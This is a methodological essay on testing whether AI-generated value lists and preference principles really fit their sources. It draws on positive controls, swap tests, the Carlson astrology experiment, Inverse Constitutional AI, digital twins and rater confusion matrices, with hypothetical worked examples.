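The questionnaire summaries served as a *positive control*, a condition in which the information is known to be present, so that competent raters ought to succeed. A little algebra shows why a forced-choice test needs one. Let *c* be the chance level, *g* the share of descriptions that contain enough information to identify their owner, and *s* the share of those that raters can actually recognise. If raters guess at the rest, their expected accuracy is

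*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s* × *g*.

When *s* is zero, accuracy equals chance however many of the descriptions are informative. A poor result in the main test could therefore come from bad descriptions or incapable raters. In a positive control, *g* is 1, so accuracy gives an estimate of *s*. For Wyman and Vyse's students, *s* is about 0.6, as if 60% had recognised their questionnaire summary and the rest had guessed.

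Suppose employees try to pick their own bank's list out of four, so chance is 25%. They succeed 70% of the time with lists by well-informed insiders and 40% with lists from a language model. Then *s* is 0.6 and *g* is one third, so about a third of the generated lists contain something that employees can recognise. But if they succeed only 28% of the time with the insiders' lists, we can learn almost nothing about the model from a score of 26% for the generated lists.

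### The dispute over the astrologers' matches

Carlson based his case against astrology on the other part of the experiment, which did not depend on people knowing themselves. The astrologers chose correctly 34.5% of the time, which was close to chance and 3.3 standard deviations below their prediction. They were no more accurate when they rated a match as close. Carlson concluded that the experiment "clearly refutes the astrological hypothesis".

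Ertel (2009), a psychologist, disagreed in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*. The astrologers had also named a second choice, and Carlson had planned to check how often the correct profile came first or second. Ertel counted 86 such cases out of 116, compared with about 77 expected by chance (p = 0.054). He also reanalysed the astrologers' ratings of each profile on a scale from 1 to 10. Higher ratings went to correct profiles slightly more often than expected by chance (p = 0.037).

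Both p-values are one-sided, and neither is close to Carlson's threshold, which corresponds to about 0.006. The ratings are hardly independent evidence, although Ertel calls them a replication, because the same astrologers gave them for the same charts and profiles. He also had to read the numbers off Carlson's published graphs. Of the 19 ratings of 9 or 10, which marked what the astrologers considered the best matches, only 5 went to the correct profile.

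The ranking result could still reflect a weak ability. An astrologer who could only rule out one clearly wrong profile, and then guessed, would rank the correct one first and second equally often, and each more often than chance. The actual counts were 40 first and 46 second, a difference that could easily be chance. Such an ability would be far weaker than Carlson's advisers predicted.

*Support for Astrology from the Carlson Double-blind Experiment* (McRitchie, 2011) and *U-turn in Carlson's Astrology Test?* (Currey, 2011) argue that the astrologers succeeded, whereas Ertel considered the results insufficient to verify astrology.

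Critics also suspect that Carlson accidentally switched the volunteers' data with the comparison group's. Ertel calls this unverifiable, but correcting such a switch would change little. The volunteers would have picked their own readings 45% of the time, against 34% for the comparison group. That difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, and 45% would still fall short of the threshold for a result above chance.

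The objections to the design are more serious. Carlson drew the two wrong profiles at random from a group of mostly students, so they could be very similar to the right one. Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer who had advised him, withdrew partly for this reason and complained that he had followed none of her suggestions. The psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that Carlson hid the volunteers' sex, even though the inventory scores men and women by different norms. Carlson hid it because astrologers who knew it might have eliminated profiles without using the chart.

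A positive control could have settled much of this, but the astrologers' part had none. For example, Carlson could have replaced some charts with character sketches by the volunteers' close friends. If the astrologers had matched the sketches to the right profiles, that would have shown that the profiles were readable and different enough to tell apart, and that the failure lay with the charts. Carlson's result still refutes his advisers' prediction, but without this check his broader conclusion is too strong for one experiment.

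Later tests make it look unlikely that astrologers can match charts to people well enough to be useful. McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry into the Validity of Astrology*, asked six astrologers to match 23 charts to detailed files on the charts' owners. The astrologers did no better than chance or than a person with no training in astrology, and they did not agree with one another. McRitchie objects that all the charts' owners were 30 or 31, which made their charts similar.

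In *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) gave 152 astrologers long descriptions of 12 people and asked them to pick each person's chart from a set of five. No two charts in a set had the same Sun or Moon sign. The astrologers averaged 2.49 correct answers (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.70), where chance would give 2.4. More than half believed afterwards that they had got more than five right, but none of the astrologers scored that high.

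Seventeen confirmed professionals averaged 3.29 (p = 0.003). Greenberg and Ferretti ran that analysis only after seeing the other results, and warn that such analyses easily produce flukes. Because everyone judged the same 12 people, one or two charts that happened to appeal to professionals could also have raised all their scores. This test had no positive control either, but most of the astrologers expected to do well and thought afterwards that they had.

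### The same controls for value lists

A test of generated value lists can use all of these precautions. For the positive control, a few experienced employees from different departments of each bank write a list of its values, and other employees serve as raters. The researcher should first run a swap test on these lists, because even experienced employees can be wrong about their own bank and the control only works if its lists are good. The lists should also have the same length and format as the generated ones. Employees might recognise their bank from a page of anecdotes but not from eight value words, and the researcher could then learn little about the generated lists from their success with the anecdotes.

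If the raters fail even with good insider lists, the researcher should either change the task before judging the model, perhaps by adding fuller definitions, or rely on the swap test instead.

A generic list is as useful here as in a swap test because, like Forer's sketch, it lets the researcher measure how highly people rate a description that would suit anyone. If employees rate their own bank's list at 4.1 out of 5 and the generic one at 4.0, almost all of the approval comes from values that would suit any bank. The researcher can also offer the generic list as a fifth option in the forced choice, to see how many employees prefer it to their own bank's.

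Generic lists can also reveal faults in the procedure. Suppose the researcher makes four equally generic lists and assigns them to the banks at random. Employees should then pick the list assigned to their own bank no more often than chance. If they do better, something other than the values is revealing the answer, such as a file name or the order of the lists.

Blinding matters because people read meaning into a description once they know whom it is supposed to describe. Carlson (1988), in *Astrology*, describes a group of astrologers who thought they had the natal chart of the singer Petula Clark. The descriptions they drew from it matched her personality, but the chart belonged to the murderer Charles Manson. Value lists should therefore carry only code numbers, and someone who has no contact with the raters should keep the key. Raters also shouldn't know which lists came from a model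 and which from insiders, since they may have opinions about AI. Editors also have to remove names and any words that identify the sector.

The people who believe in the generated lists should predict the result before the test, as Carlson's advisers did. They should also say whether only first choices count, which would have prevented much of the argument with Ertel. If they predict 40% accuracy with four options, Carlson's formula gives a sample of about 134, and more if colleagues tend to give the same answers. Suppose 44 of the 134 employees (33%) then choose correctly. That is 2.1 standard deviations above chance and 1.7 below the prediction, so by Carlson's rule the result would support neither side.

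## Exchanging generated principles between people and between groups

The Australian employees and Carlson's astrologers did not judge AI-written text. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model write short lists of principles for different people, then swapped the lists between people. This is close to a swap test, but the principles are rules for choosing between two AI answers, and the fit scores come from people's choices instead of a survey.

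Each list worked best for the person or group it came from. But the researchers had picked people and groups that differed from one another and scored each list on the same choices the model had used to write it, and both decisions made this result more likely.

### From choices to principles

AI developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Findeis and colleagues reverse constitutional AI by starting from such choices, instead of written principles, and looking for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same ones. For a list *c* of at most *n* principles, they want to maximise

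agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)),

where *p*ₒ are the people's choices and *p*ₘ(*c*) are the choices a model makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of choices that are the same, and it serves as the fit score.

In this method, a model first looks at one choice at a time and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering algorithm then groups similar rules, and the researchers keep one at random from each group. Next, a model applies each remaining rule to every pair of answers and either votes for one answer or marks the rule as irrelevant. Finally, the researchers drop rules that don't help or that rarely apply, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top few.

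To score the finished list, a model reads it and makes all the choices again. Findeis and colleagues also ran a model without any list, which often does well because its default preferences are similar to most people's. This baseline serves the same purpose as a generic list in a swap test.

### Two users and two regions

The first exchange was between two users of Chatbot Arena, a public service where people compare answers from different models. User A had made 12 choices and User B had made 9, and GPT-4o wrote three principles for each user.

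The second exchange used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 models. Group A's data were 30 pairs of answers judged by people born in one region, and Group B's were 80 pairs judged by people born in another. The table shows how many choices the model reproduced, averaged over six runs.

| Choices by | With their own list | With the other list | With no list |
|---|---|---|---|
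| User A | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B | 94.4% | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Group A | 77.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 61.5% | 37.9% | 57.1% |

The own-list advantage is about 12 percentage points for the users and 25 for the groups. For the users, this is a difference of only 2.5 choices out of 21. The model reproduced an average of 19.7 choices with the user's own list, 17.2 with a swapped list, and 18 with no list.

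For the groups, more than half of the advantage comes from the swapped lists doing worse than no list. With Group A's list, the model reproduced only 37.9% of Group B's choices, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Group A's principles mostly favour concise answers, while Group B's often favour more detail, so Group A's list often led the model to the wrong choice. Group B's own list improved on no list by only 4.4 points. A large own-list advantage can therefore mean that the wrong lists lower accuracy, even if the right ones raise it little. Reporting the result for a generic list, or for no list, separates these two effects.

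The researchers told the model to choose at random when the rules did not apply, so it should have scored about 50% on User A's conversations if User B's rules were irrelevant to them. It scored 83.3%, the same as with no list. Either some of the rules were broad enough to apply to both users, or the model kept relying on its own judgement.

Findeis and colleagues conclude that the lists "successfully capture individual differences" between the two users. But a permutation test with only two lists could not give a p-value below 1/2. The six runs don't change this, because they repeat the procedure on the same two people.

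### Lists scored on the choices they came from

The researchers had too few choices to set some aside for testing, so they used the same ones to generate and to score each list. They acknowledge this and consider it acceptable because they wanted to explain these particular choices, not predict new ones. However, it makes the exchange unequal, because a list that stays with its source is scored on the choices it was written to explain, while a swapped list is scored on choices that were not used to generate it.

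With so few choices, a rule can fit well by luck. If User B had chosen at random, a rule unrelated to the choices that votes on all nine would match at least eight with a probability of 10/512, or about 2%. Among 50 such rules, about one on average would do this well, and the filtering step would keep it.

The prompt made the problem worse because it required rules specific to the samples and forbade generic ones. One of User A's lists has a rule favouring the answer that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", and another has one favouring context about the word "plagiarism". User B's lists are mostly about how stories end. A rule about the Beatles naturally doesn't help with User B's stories, but it probably wouldn't help with User A's next conversation either.

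The same thing can happen with organisations. Suppose two banks have identical values, and their average ratings have a variance of 0.60 across the value items. Surveying 30 employees adds a sampling variance of 0.06, as in the earlier example of split workforces. A model reads the answers of 30 employees at the first bank and writes a list that reproduces their average ratings perfectly.

| Employees who score the first bank's list | Expected fit |
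|---|---|
| The 30 whose answers the model read | 1.00 |
| 30 others at the first bank | 0.91 |
| 30 at the second bank | 0.91 |

If the researcher uses the first and third rows, the own-list advantage is 0.09, almost the same as for the four delivery companies, even though the banks do not differ. With four identical banks and four lists written this way, the true assignment would always have the highest total, so the permutation test would give a p-value of 1/24. The lists are not exchangeable, because each one copies the answers used to score it.

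Testing on held-out employees solves the problem, since the second and third rows are equal. Holding out some of the questions instead would not be enough, because the same 30 people would answer the remaining questions. The list would still have an advantage with them if, for example, most of them happened to be accountants.

Findeis and colleagues did use separate data in other experiments. In one, they reversed people's choices so that the worse answer counted as correct, and generated lists from 65 reversed choices. GPT-4o reproduced 66% of 65 new choices with these lists and 27% without a list, so the lists contained information that also applied to new choices.

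They also generated lists from 100 choices that favoured helpful answers and from another 100 that favoured harmless ones, then tested both kinds of list on 1,000 held-out choices of each kind. The model did better with a list than without one on the kind of choice the list came from, but the lists did not appear to transfer well to the other kind. This is better evidence than the exchange between users, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, for example when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

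Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much accuracy lists of generated principles lose on new data. They generated 30-principle lists from 520 to 800 choices in each of three datasets, using six sets of models. A majority vote, with one vote per principle, was 69.5% accurate on the original choices and 60.7% accurate on new ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the lists lost about 45% of their margin over chance.

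The loss was much smaller, from 66.4% to 64.5%, when a model chose after reading the whole list. One likely reason is that the researchers had selected the principles to do well in a majority vote on the original choices. The model can also rely on its own preferences, which work equally well on old and new data. Findeis and colleagues also scored their lists by having a model read the whole list, so reusing the data may not have inflated their results much. But they had only 9 and 12 choices from the users, and a loss measured on hundreds of choices is a poor guide to the loss with so few.

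### Sources chosen because they differ

Findeis and colleagues chose the two Chatbot Arena users because their preferences differed, and warn that the result will vary for other pairs. This choice gives the exchange another advantage, which held-out data would not remove. The exchange can show that lists for two dissimilar people differ in useful ways, but not how lists for two ordinary users would compare.

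The selection in PRISM went further. People in Group A rank Mistral-7b unusually high, and the researchers kept only their pairs in which the person had preferred Mistral's answer. People in Group B rank Llama-2-7b unusually low, and the researchers kept only their pairs in which the person had rejected Llama's answer.

In Group A's data, the correct choice is therefore always Mistral's answer. A list that only described Mistral's style would fit all 30 pairs, whoever made the choices. Group A's lists favour short answers without repetition. That may be why these people like Mistral, or it may just be how Mistral's answers differ from those of other models. The researchers could check by applying the same filter to people born elsewhere. If Group A's list reproduced those people's choices for Mistral equally well, it would describe Mistral more than Group A.

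A researcher testing value lists could make a similar mistake by surveying only the employees who praised innovation at one bank and only those who complained about bureaucracy at another. The lists would then be easy to match to the banks, even if both workforces had the same mix of opinions.

### Profiles that many people can share

How much a swap reduces accuracy depends on how many people a single description can fit. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of this. In the study, a language model reads some of a person's ratings, such as whether comments are toxic, and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses this *value profile* to predict the person's held-out ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

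They measured the information in a profile by how much it improves the predictions. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The usable information is

average loss with no information about the person − average loss with the profile.

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 when the model sees the person's earlier ratings, and 0.85 when it sees the profile instead. The ratings contain 0.20 of usable information and the profile contains 0.15, so the profile has kept 75% of the usable information. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% on four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments.

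Describing the typical person does not raise the score on this measure, because the second model can already predict how people usually rate each item without any information about the individual. In this respect, the measure is stricter than an ordinary fit score. But the 70% is a share of what can be learned from the earlier ratings, which may be small.

Sorensen and colleagues then asked how many different profiles they needed. They took 100 people's profiles and calculated how well each one predicted the ratings of every person in the training half. This produced a very large fit matrix, but they used it to form groups, not to test whether people's own profiles fitted them best. They selected the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions when each person used the best-fitting profile in the set. They then assigned new people to a profile using some of their ratings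 and tested the predictions on the rest.

Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information for toxicity and 51% for political opinions, and eight did about as well as giving everyone their own. On those datasets, exchanging profiles between people in the same group would therefore lose little information. The loss might be somewhat greater with an ordinary member's profile, since the eight were the best of 100. The eight profiles kept much less on the other two datasets, though still at least 20%. Sorensen and colleagues say they can't fully tell whether opinions on those subjects are really more varied or their method missed the best groups.

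If companies also fall into a few types, the choice of companies could decide the result of a swap test. Suppose there are two types, with four companies in each. Every list has a fit of 0.60 with its own company's employees, 0.58 with employees at companies of the same type and 0.40 with employees at the other four.

| Companies in the test | Own-list advantage |
|---|---|
| Two of the same type | 0.02 |
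| All eight | 0.12 |
| One of each type | 0.20 |

All three tests use the same lists. A researcher who chose one company of each type because the contrast seemed interesting would report ten times the advantage of one who chose two similar companies. Both results would be correct, but the 0.20 advantage comes almost entirely from the difference between types.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, chose value profiles that were as different as possible. They had 959 Americans complete a questionnaire on 19 basic human values and kept 152 of the resulting profiles. They grouped people by their most important value, then repeatedly added the profile farthest from those already selected. This covers the range of possible values with fewer profiles, which suits their aim of testing whether a model can adapt its advice to all kinds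 of users.

One model gave advice on personal dilemmas, and another rated how strongly each value came through in the answers. The fit score was Spearman's correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, for the values relevant to the dilemma. The score was 0.13 when the advising model had no information about the user, 0.29 when it had the full profile, and 0.37 when it had only the few values that mattered most for the question. Additional training for particular values raised the score to 0.52.

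Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored each answer only against the profile of the user it was meant for. A swap would score it against other users' profiles too. The fit would probably drop sharply with 152 people chosen to be unlike each other, but it might drop much less with 152 people picked at random from the 959. Some of the fit requires no knowledge of the user, since generic advice scored 0.13. That score ranged from −0.04 to 0.24 depending on the user's most important value, so generic advice suited some users better than others.

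Human readers noticed the adaptation less than these correlations might suggest. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the values the adviser was meant to emphasise at 4.62 in the adapted answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and the ratings of irrelevant values hardly changed.

### Different models, different principles

A list also depends on the model that writes it. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini generate principles from the same PRISM choices. The model reproduced 65.7% of new choices with DeepSeek's list and 66.0% with GPT-4o mini's. Yet many of DeepSeek's first ten principles concerned understanding the user and relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving advice on cash flow. The researchers picked these two runs because the accuracies were so close, so we can't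 tell from them how often such different lists fit about equally well. But they show that a good fit score does not identify one correct list.

Models also interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues gave six models the same principles and the same pairs of answers. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they chose the same answer 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time on repeated runs, so random variation accounts for much but not all of the disagreement. The researchers also rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed, but agreement between models barely changed (73.0%).

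Part of the fit score may therefore come from the model that applies the list. If that model's preferences happen to match a user's, it will do well on the user's choices with almost any list. As with employees who agree with everything, this effect cancels out only if it raises the scores of all lists equally. It may not, because the model relies more on its own preferences when a list is vague.

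Having employees rate the value lists avoids this second problem, since no model has to apply them, but the first problem remains. A researcher should have at least two models write lists for the same companies and run the swap test separately for each model. If only one model's lists pass, the result supports that model's lists and not AI-generated value lists in general. If both models' lists pass but have little in common, each may have found a different part of what makes the companies distinctive. Researchers would still need to check the lists directly with employees before anyone presented either one as the company's values.

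### Simulated individuals

Researchers who simulate particular people with language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. These simulations, often called *digital twins*, answer questions as the person would, based on earlier answers or an interview. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a dataset of over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. The twins' predictions were 68–72% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions again later. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which twins based on two-hour interviews matched 72.8% of people's survey answers, while the same people matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later.

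As with a single fit score, these figures don't show how much of the twins' accuracy is specific to the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins built from a person's complete data with twins built from demographics alone. Accuracy was 0.748 with the complete data and 0.746 with only demographics, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Any two people with the same demographics would have the same demographics-only twin, so nearly all of the accuracy required no information about the individual beyond demographics.

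The complete data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, but *Who are you?* (2026) reports that this correlation averaged only 0.20 across 164 outcomes. It is calculated across people, so it would fall to about zero on average if a researcher shuffled the twins among people, and the 0.20 reflects what the right twin adds. The twins therefore contain only a little information about their own people, which the accuracy figures don't show.

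A high correlation across one person's answers to many questions would be weaker evidence, because it partly reflects the average profile that people share. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cautions that such a match does not by itself show that the twins capture differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Average errors could be low even though many predictions stayed close to what the model would expect of anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

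Results also depend on who judges a twin. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) showed real and simulated answers to five strangers and to seven people who knew the person. The strangers chose some simulations' answers at least as often as the real ones, while the acquaintances favoured the real ones. Similarly, people outside a company might find a generated value list more convincing than an accurate one because it fits their idea of what a company's values should be. The design in *Who are you?* would allow a stricter comparison because a machine and the person's friends both impersonate the same person, so the friends can serve as a positive control.

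The twins would also suit a full swap test. Researchers could score each twin against every other person's real answers without new interviews or surveys. With 2,000 people, this would give almost four million pairings of a twin with the wrong person. The most informative pairings would match a twin with someone of the same age, sex, education and politics.

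## Human and model raters naming the source of a list

Once the researcher has the fit matrix for the four delivery companies, they can use a forced-choice test to see whether raters can tell the same lists apart by reading them. Each rater sees one list without the company's name, next to four short summaries of what employees reported, one for each company. The rater picks the summary that seems to match the list. Raters don't need to know anything about the companies, because they can see everything they are supposed to compare.

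Suppose 25 raters see each list. Their invented answers form the following confusion matrix, with the correct answers in bold.

| List shown | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **16** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 64% |
| B | 10 | **9** | 3 | 3 | 36% |
| C | 11 | 3 | **8** | 3 | 32% |
| D | 9 | 4 | 3 | **9** | 36% |
| All lists | 46 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 42% |

The raters were right 42 times out of 100, more than guessing would usually produce with a chance level of 25%. List A had by far the highest *hit rate* (the share of its raters who chose correctly), at 64%, but part of that comes from a habit of answering A. Raters chose summary A 46 times in all, and 30 of those choices were wrong.

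Raters who chose each of the four summaries as often as the real raters did, but without looking at the list, would be right 46% of the time for list A, 20% for B, 16% for C and 18% for D. The real raters beat these figures by 18, 16, 16 and 18 percentage points, so list A's lead almost disappears by this measure.

The four percentages for the imaginary raters add up to 100, so they average 25% whatever the raters' habits. As with the four banks whose employees all picked the same strategy, the overall chance level stays at 25% as long as each list appears equally often.

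### Precision, kappa and the unbiased hit rate

*Precision* is how often a given answer is correct. When a rater chooses summary A, the list is A's in only 16 of 46 cases. The psychologist Hugh Wagner's *unbiased hit rate* is the hit rate multiplied by the precision, so it reaches 1 only if raters always choose A for list A and never for any other list. Its chance level differs between companies because it depends on how often raters choose each company's summary.

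| | Hit rate | Precision | Unbiased hit rate | Its chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 35% | 0.223 | 0.115 |
| B | 36% | 45% | 0.162 | 0.050 |
| C | 32% | 50% | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| D | 36% | 50% | 0.180 | 0.045 |

List A still has the highest unbiased hit rate, but it exceeds its own chance level by the smallest margin (0.108, compared with 0.112 to 0.135 for the other lists). A researcher who left out the last column would again conclude that list A was the easiest to recognise.

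Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, rescales accuracy so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

(0.42 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.23.

Kappa normally corrects for uneven answers, but here it does not reveal the problem with summary A. The agreement expected by chance is 0.25 × (0.46 + 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.18), which equals 0.25 however raters distribute their answers. The kappa of 0.23 is therefore just the 42% on another scale, and it is the result one would get if 23% of raters recognised the list and the rest guessed.

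### Which companies the raters confuse

In more than half of the 58 mistakes, the rater chose company A. Ten raters attributed B's list to A, but only four attributed A's list to B. If raters confused the two only because the companies are alike, one would expect similar numbers in both directions.

The fit matrix doesn't explain the preference. Employees at company A had an average fit of 0.44 with the four lists, and employees at the other companies averaged 0.42 to 0.45. Perhaps summary A matches what people expect of any delivery company, or it was the first one on the page.

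The researcher can remove this preference and still see which companies are hard to tell apart. For each pair, multiply the two correct counts and divide by the product of the two counts of confusion. For A and B, this gives (16 × 9)/(4 × 10) = 3.6. A ratio of 1 means that raters can't tell the two apart, and higher ratios mean that they can do so more easily. If a habit makes every rater three times as likely to choose summary A, it multiplies both the 16 and the 10 by the same factor, which then cancels. (This assumes that the habit is equally strong for every list.)

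| Pair | Ratio | Total fit lost when the two lists are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| A and D | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| B and D | 6.8 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 8.0 | 0.28 |

The last column comes from the fit matrix. In this example, raters have the most trouble with the pairs whose lists lose the least fit in a swap. In real data, this pattern would be a good sign that raters were responding to the values. If raters mostly confused C and D, which the employees' answers separate best, that would suggest something else was guiding them.

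However, the ratios depend on very small counts. If one of the three raters who attributed list A to D had chosen C instead, the ratio for A and C would fall from 5.8 to 3.9.

### Models that recognise the company

A language model can do the same task thousands of times at little cost, but its training data may include a real delivery company's careers page, press coverage and employee reviews. No rater can remember the four companies used here, because they are invented.

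*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested whether models could predict share prices from news. The researchers replaced company names with "the company" and removed people's names, dates and share prices. They then tested whether a model could still recognise the company in each of 400 masked news summaries by having it choose among four companies of similar size in the same sector.

Six commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time. An open-weights model, one that anyone can download, managed only 32%.

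The researchers compared these results with 28% rather than 25%, because a guess based only on how much news each candidate usually has would be right 28% of the time. That guess would have been right 36% of the time if they had drawn the wrong answers at random instead of matching them to the right answer in news activity.

Models can also name a company without a list of options. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the names in transcripts of 327 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. A model with 27 billion parameters gave the company's exact stock symbol for 66% of the transcripts. None of the transcripts it got right contained the symbol, so the model couldn't have copied it.

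Greve and Sablica (2025) report the highest rates in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*. They removed company names, executives' names and web addresses from 35 earnings calls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still named the right company for 93.4% of the passages tested, and GPT-4o for 88.8%. When they swapped organisation and product names with those in similar passages from other companies' calls, the rates fell to 60.2% and 56.4%.

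These passages were unusually easy, though, because they were the roughly 4% that the researchers could use for the exchange, and so contained names of organisations and products. But details that are harmless on their own can also identify a company together. In a call by the chipmaker AMD, the remaining clues were a "Financial Analyst Day", the date May 6 and New York, which Greve and Sablica say are enough for many models to identify the company.

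A list of eight values contains far fewer details than an earnings call, so models will probably recognise fewer companies from it. Still, a single phrase may be enough to identify a company. Suppose a delivery company advertises "every parcel by noon", and a model includes "punctuality: we keep our noon promise" in the company's list of values. The company's employees report that the noon deadline leaves them no time to help customers or drive safely, and that managers ignore late parcels as long as the figures look good. A rater who notices the word "noon" in both texts will match them correctly, even though the employees have described a company that does not value punctuality in practice.

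Words from the sector, such as "patients", can give away a hospital's list in the same way.

A model can pick the right summary even when the list and the summary have no words in common. It may recognise the company from the list, remember what reviewers say about working there, and choose the summary that resembles the reviews. Suppose it recognises the company from half the lists and picks the right summary for 60% of those, then guesses the rest with 25% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25%, or 42.5%. This is about the same as the human raters' score, although the model did not compare the listed values with what employees reported.

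Recognising a company doesn't always affect a model's answer. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, the model that recognised 74% of the companies made hardly better forecasts when it saw their names. The rank correlation between its forecasts and the day's price moves was 0.026 with masked news and 0.029 with unmasked news. Recognition is a much more serious problem in an identification test, where the company's identity is practically the answer, than in a forecasting test, where it is only a possible shortcut.

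### What masking removes

The obvious remedy is to mask the lists and the summaries. Simple masking replaces names with placeholders. *Entity neutering*, a more thorough method from finance research, uses a language model to mask and paraphrase the text, and also removes slogans and references to the industry.

Neither method guarantees that a model can't recognise the company. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that masking did not stop models from recalling economic and financial data they had memorised, and neither did telling them to respect a historical cut-off date. Telling a model to ignore everything outside the list is therefore unlikely to be enough.

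Masking also removes real information, as *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed with earnings calls. GPT-4o mini used call transcripts to estimate how likely each company was to have its credit rating lowered. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data was very unlikely to include the outcomes. The model still predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from versions masked with either method.

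Wu and colleagues attribute about 41% of the loss to missing or different evidence and the other 59% to the model reading the same passages differently. In their example, laying off 10,000 people is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology company, and a reader of the masked text can't tell which kind of company it is.

Value lists can lose information in the same way. If an editor shortens "care with fragile parcels" to "care", readers can no longer infer the industry from the list. But if employees at company C handle fragile parcels with unusual care, the editor has also deleted something true and distinctive.

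A drop in accuracy after masking, say from 42% to 30%, is therefore ambiguous. To interpret it, the researcher can ask employees to rate the masked and unmasked versions of all four lists. If the own-list advantage in their ratings stays the same, masking mostly removed clues. If the advantage shrinks too, masking also removed some of the values that made the lists fit.

### Finding out what the rater used

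Several easy checks can help show why raters answered correctly. In one, the model writes a list for "a parcel-delivery company" without naming any. This list has no right answer, so raters' choices reflect only their habits and how typical each summary is. If 12 of 25 raters match it to summary A, the 64% hit rate for list A should be compared with 48% rather than 25%.

Anyone running the test should also check whether any simple rule beats chance, as the researchers did with news activity. For example, a large company may have both a longer list and a longer summary. If a rule that matches texts by length gets 35% right, a rater has to score above 35%.

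For real companies, the rater model should also try the task with only the company's name. Efe and colleagues used this control with a model that judged which of several matched companies would later have to correct its accounts. The model scored 0.665 with the full transcript and 0.651 with only the name and date, where 0.5 is chance. The transcript may still have helped, since adding it to a model that already used public information and the name-only result raised the score by 0.060, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.13.

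If a rater model can pick the right employee summary from a company's name alone, the researcher should also ask it which company each list describes. If it can do both, the risk is greatest that it will match lists to summaries by recognising the company instead of comparing the texts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* set a 40% recognition limit in advance, and all six commercial models failed. A researcher testing value lists could set a similar limit and use only the raters that pass, which might be weaker models or people who don't know the companies.

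Efe and colleagues' model recognised 71% of the calls by companies with no correction on record, but only 57% of those by companies that later made one. They suggest that how well known a company is may be informative. If company A is well known and the other three are not, a high hit rate for list A may reflect that difference in fame.

The order of the options can distort the results even when the rater recognises nothing. Suppose a model knows the answer 23% of the time and otherwise picks the first summary. If the order is always A, B, C, D, the model identifies list A every time and each of the others 23% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 42%, the same as if it had guessed at random when unsure, but list A appears perfectly recognisable. If a script mistakenly puts the correct summary first every time, the model gets everything right.

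Shuffling the summaries removes this advantage. With a model, the researcher can also ask each question four times, moving the first summary to the end each time. A model that always picks the first option will then name each of the four companies once, which shows that it is choosing by position. If it chooses the same summary in every order, something in that summary must be causing the choice.

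The rater should also be a different model from the one that wrote the lists, because that model could use its own associations with each company to identify the source. This precaution has limits, since a model from another developer may have learned the same associations from the same web pages.

### Letting raters say that they cannot tell

A forced choice doesn't distinguish raters who have no idea from raters who are sure. Adding a "cannot tell" option does, but it also lets cautious raters raise their apparent accuracy by answering only the easy cases. If raters choose "cannot tell" in 60 of 100 cases and get 28 of the other 40 right, their accuracy is 70% on the cases they answered. This figure is worth reporting alongside one that counts each "cannot tell" as a quarter of a correct answer, which gives 28 + 15, or 43%, and can be compared with the result of an ordinary forced choice.

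In some trials, the researcher should also replace the correct summary with one from a fifth company. A careful rater should then say "cannot tell" more often. If the share of "cannot tell" answers hardly changes, the rater's confidence depends little on whether a good match is available.

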